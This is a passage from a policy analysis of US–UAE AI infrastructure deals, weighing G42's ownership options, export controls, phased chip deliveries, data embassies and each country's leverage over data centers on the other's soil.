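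G42 can also apply for renewed approval without changing anything. BIS has 30 days to decide and five more to notify the applicant, so G42 should apply by about March 2 to have an answer before the deadline.

### The talks about selling a stake

In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين*. By September, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and another option was to set up a new company in the United States, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

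G42 later told EnterpriseAM that it already has "substantial ties to the United States" through its partnerships, shareholders and American entities, and that it will comply with all requirements. This statement doesn't commit G42 to anything, and it sounds like the start of an argument that the company is already American enough.

TNW overstates the protection American ownership offers when it argues that this is the only structure that would not need renewing. The eight American companies on the approved list are there with no expiry date, but BIS could remove any of them by issuing a new rule. A sale might free G42 from the April deadline, but the company would still depend on Washington's goodwill.

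### Three ways to become American

**Incorporation in the United States** would change the least. G42 could create an American parent company in which its current shareholders hold the same stakes. American courts could reach that company more easily, and it would have to follow the rules for American companies everywhere it operates. But Sheikh Tahnoon could remain chairman, and the current owners could still choose the managers.

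Becoming an American company would hurt G42's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI", which promises governments that they can use its data centers and keep legal control of their data. The CLOUD Act would then let US authorities with a warrant demand that data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American status would "fatally compromise" the sales pitch. G42 began developing its secure systems partly because of that law, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

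American majority ownership could give Washington more leverage. If one American company held 51% and controlled the board, it could replace managers, refuse Chinese customers and reject an Emirati request for special treatment. Washington could pressure that owner at home. But if dozens of American funds split the 51%, an Emirati group with the other 49% might still run the company in practice.

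A sale would also put more American property within Abu Dhabi's reach. Epoch AI estimates that the full 1 GW of Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion. If G42 owned all of it, free of debt, the American shareholders' part would be worth:

0.51 × $37.9 billion ≈ $19 billion

American owners would lose their investment if the Emirati government seized the site. They would also lose some of it if Washington cut off the supply of chips, so they would have good reason to lobby against a cutoff. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already have that incentive as minority shareholders. American ownership could therefore make it harder for Washington to carry out its threat.

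As a compromise, G42 could put its most sensitive chips and systems into an American company with its own board and keep the rest of its business. The United States already uses a similar arrangement for foreign-owned defense contractors. The American arm of Britain's BAE Systems, for example, has American outside directors on its board who protect classified work from the parent company. Washington would gain a say over customers and administrator accounts, its main concerns, and G42's owners could still collect the profits.

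This would be the best deal for both sides, as long as the unit's own staff ran the machines. If it hired G42's engineers to run them, the separation would be mostly formal.

Under all three arrangements, the Emirati state would still control the land, electricity, cables and work visas, and it could use its emergency powers against an American company. A board in Virginia could forbid G42's staff to hand over a password, but it could not restore the electricity if the state cut it off.

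### Which other proposals would help?

Other proposals deal with operation, location or timing instead of ownership.

| Proposal | Threat it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| American companies operate most of the capacity | The host taking over the machines and using them | More American business within the host's reach |
| Limits on computing held abroad | The host withholding computing | Fewer places to build while American sites are scarce |
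| Best models' weights stay in the United States | The host stealing or copying a model | Weaker or less secure service for Gulf customers |
| Phased chip deliveries | The host seizing chips or breaking security promises | Slower construction and more expensive loans |
| Backup capacity in other countries | The host withholding computing | Paying for capacity that is often idle |
| Written government guarantees | Sudden action by either government | Less freedom to act in a crisis |

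### American operation

Under the draft terms reported in 2025, American companies would get 80% of the chips going to the UAE. If they operated the same share of the 5 GW campus, they would run 4 GW of it. These companies could lock out a customer at once, and a host that seized their servers would need weeks or months to make them useful.

American operation protects the machines from misuse but not from a power cut. It could even make a power cut more damaging to the United States, because it increases the amount of American computing that Abu Dhabi could withhold. A blackout at a site that G42 ran for Emirati ministries, by contrast, would mostly hurt Emiratis.

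G42 offers Washington a partial substitute for an American operator. It runs its advanced chips under what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security rules that covers both physical diversion of the chips and access to the systems, as Core42's chief executive explained in Combs's report. Washington would get some of the information that an American operator could provide, but not the operator's ability to shut the system down.

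### Limits on computing held abroad

The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many AI chips companies could install in each country, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The most trusted companies from allied nations could have placed up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing in any one country outside the closest allies. MeriTalk gives the same percentage but doesn't mention that it applied to each country separately.

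Such a limit would have affected OpenAI's plans in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI's capacity doubles each year from its 2025 level, it will have about 7.6 GW by early 2028, and the limit would be:

7.6 GW × 0.07 ≈ 0.53 GW

About half of Stargate UAE's 1 GW would then have to serve someone else. If OpenAI's capacity triples each year instead, the limit would be 1.2 GW and the whole cluster would fit within it. The rule would also have to count rented chips, because G42 probably owns the chips OpenAI will use.

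A limit for each country could still leave too much American computing in the Gulf as a whole. If every American company put 7% of its computing in the UAE and another 7% in Saudi Arabia, the two countries would together hold 14%, more than the companies could easily do without. A combined limit of 10% for the Gulf would make more sense. But it would not stop a company from putting its one irreplaceable training run there, so the limit should come with a requirement to keep essential work elsewhere.

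### Keeping the best models at home

Egan recommends that the United States keep the training of the most advanced models at home and in its closest allies, and provide less powerful computing to other partners. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer that model weights would be "significantly harder" to secure in data centers abroad, partly because American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there.

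Gulf users could still reach a model kept in the United States over the internet, but Washington could quickly cut off their access. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. It used an unpublished letter and did not issue a rule. Two weeks later it exempted some trusted partners. Access to Fable returned on July 1, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

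The US government can still restrict a particular model, although it has abolished its general export control on model weights. Gulf governments have probably concluded that they should keep a downloaded open model ready. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that month that cutting off access to models would also damage American AI companies.

The compromise that gives up the least is to train the best models in the United States and run slightly older ones in the Gulf. A model stolen from the Gulf site would then be worth less, and closing the site would not delay the next model.

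### Phased deliveries

Washington could approve chips in installments and release each only after checking how the host had handled the previous one. If Stargate UAE received its chips in five equal installments, Washington would still be withholding 80% of them after the first delivery, but only 20% after the fourth. Its leverage would then recover as the oldest chips needed replacing.

Installments also weaken the host's threats, because a government that seized the first 200 MW would lose the remaining 800. The bargaining so far has followed a similar pattern. TNW describes three Emirati concessions, on Huawei equipment, monitoring and the Iran war, and argues that each won only temporary permission.

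TNW also claims no operator can finance a multi-gigawatt project on access it must keep earning. G42 is already doing so, but with state funding. A company that relied on bank loans would find it harder and might have to pay more interest.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has to check compliance with the Gulf agreements. *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East*, from the American Security Project, argues that the agreements' conditions are unclear and that BIS lacks the resources to enforce them. BIS lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025. The American Security Project wants Congress to raise the agency's annual budget from $171 million to about $303 million, which is less than 1% of what Stargate UAE will cost. The July rule instead loosened the limits on chip imports, letting G42 import as many chips as it can buy until April.

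### Backup capacity in other countries

Of the proposals, backup capacity would most weaken a host's threat to withhold computing. If Abu Dhabi cut off a company that could move its work to Texas or Norway, it would lose a customer and gain very little. Building a second Stargate UAE as a reserve would cost $37.9 billion, so companies would do better to keep a few percent of their capacity free across many sites.

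The backup must be somewhere that the same crisis won't reach. Suppose that each of two sites has a 5% chance of being cut off in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

A company with sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain could not count on that figure, as Iran's strikes on Amazon showed.

Gulf governments have a harder time finding a backup site than hyperscalers do. Jesse Marks, who heads the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that a hyperscaler can move work around its own worldwide network, but a state that runs its own systems often has nowhere else to run them. If the UAE put its backup in the United States, Washington could shut it down in a dispute. A site in France would be safer in that respect, but it would still need American chips, and the French government would control the electricity.

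### Written guarantees

The UAE has already signed an intergovernmental assurance agreement, which led to G42's security system, according to Combs. TNW reports that Microsoft called the agreement behind its 2024 investment in G42 binding on both governments. In public, officials and executives have described these promises as protection for American technology, but have not described any promise by Abu Dhabi to keep supplying electricity or by Washington to keep supplying chips.

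A broader agreement could cover both, and its most valuable promise would probably be a notice period. Neither government would believe a promise never to act, whatever the provocation, but a promise to give 120 days' warning commits them to much less. An operator could use that time to copy its data and rent chips elsewhere, and G42 could use it to stock up on spare parts. A government that broke the promise would also show other investors that they couldn't trust it.

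### How a data embassy works

A data embassy is a site where a country keeps its data abroad under its own law. Estonia has the best-known one. It feared that an invasion or a cyberattack could destroy the databases its government runs on, so in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg. Since 2019 it has kept copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg data center, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter Estonia's section without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM. The servers are not in Estonia's diplomatic mission, so the two countries needed a separate agreement to give them protection similar to a mission's.

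Marks describes another version, in which a state puts a very small data center inside its actual embassy. The ordinary law on diplomatic missions would help protect it, but an embassy has room for only a few racks, which is too few for an AI cluster.

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The law would let a foreign government run a data center in the kingdom under that government's own law, after the two governments signed an agreement. Other provisions would let private operators and cloud companies serve foreign customers under foreign law. The proposal was still a draft in late 2025, so it did not give anyone immunity.

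The UAE's plans are less specific. Its February 2025 framework on AI cooperation with France mentions "virtual data embassies", but a cooperation framework does not by itself protect a building from the police. EnterpriseAM reported that no Gulf state had a data embassy abroad in late October 2026, though Marks thought some had probably negotiated over one. He said the hardest part is asking a host to accept sensitive work that "you can't see, and ultimately it's not yours".

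### Why immunity would not stop a determined host

Legal immunity depends on the host country honoring it, because the host controls the police. In April 2024, Ecuadorian police broke into Mexico's embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice president of Ecuador, although international law clearly forbade it. Mexico broke off diplomatic relations and sued, but by then the man was in prison.

A host can also do harm without entering the data center. Luxembourg's officials could follow every rule about Estonia's server room while someone cut the building's electricity. A good agreement would forbid that too, but Estonia could only complain after the power was cut.

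Estonia's arrangement works well because Estonia would lose little if Luxembourg broke the agreement. Estonia keeps the original databases at home, and Luxembourg would gain almost nothing from taking encrypted copies. A host that seized a gigawatt of AI chips, by contrast, could use them even if it could not read any of the data, and the owner would have no spare set at home.

Immunity would still help in smaller disputes. A Saudi court could not routinely order an American operator to hand over a customer's files, and officials could not pass off a raid as an ordinary inspection. Those protections could matter a lot to customers such as a bank or a foreign ministry, but they would not protect anyone from a government that had decided to accept a break with the United States.

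### Emirati computing in America

Gulf companies that own data centers in the United States face the same problem in reverse. Core42 plans 80 MW of capacity in New York State and Minneapolis, equal to 40% of the first phase of Stargate UAE. The company secured $550 million in financing from HSBC in June 2026, according to EnterpriseAM.

Core42 does not need an export license for chips delivered inside the United States. If its approval lapsed in April 2027, it could keep adding chips in New York and let customers in Abu Dhabi use them over the internet. American customers could rent them too.

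But Washington would have far more power over those machines than over any in the Gulf. A court could order a search, the president could freeze the company's property in a national emergency, and the government could order the local utility to disconnect the site. Abu Dhabi could do nothing to stop them, so Core42's American sites insure it against a missile strike or an expired chip approval, but not against a serious quarrel with the United States.

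Having computing on each other's soil gives the United States and the UAE a reason for restraint. But the United States has more leverage because it can also stop the supply of new chips to the UAE, while the UAE has no similar hold over data centers in New York. The matching investment the UAE has promised would expand the exchange but wouldn't remove this imbalance.
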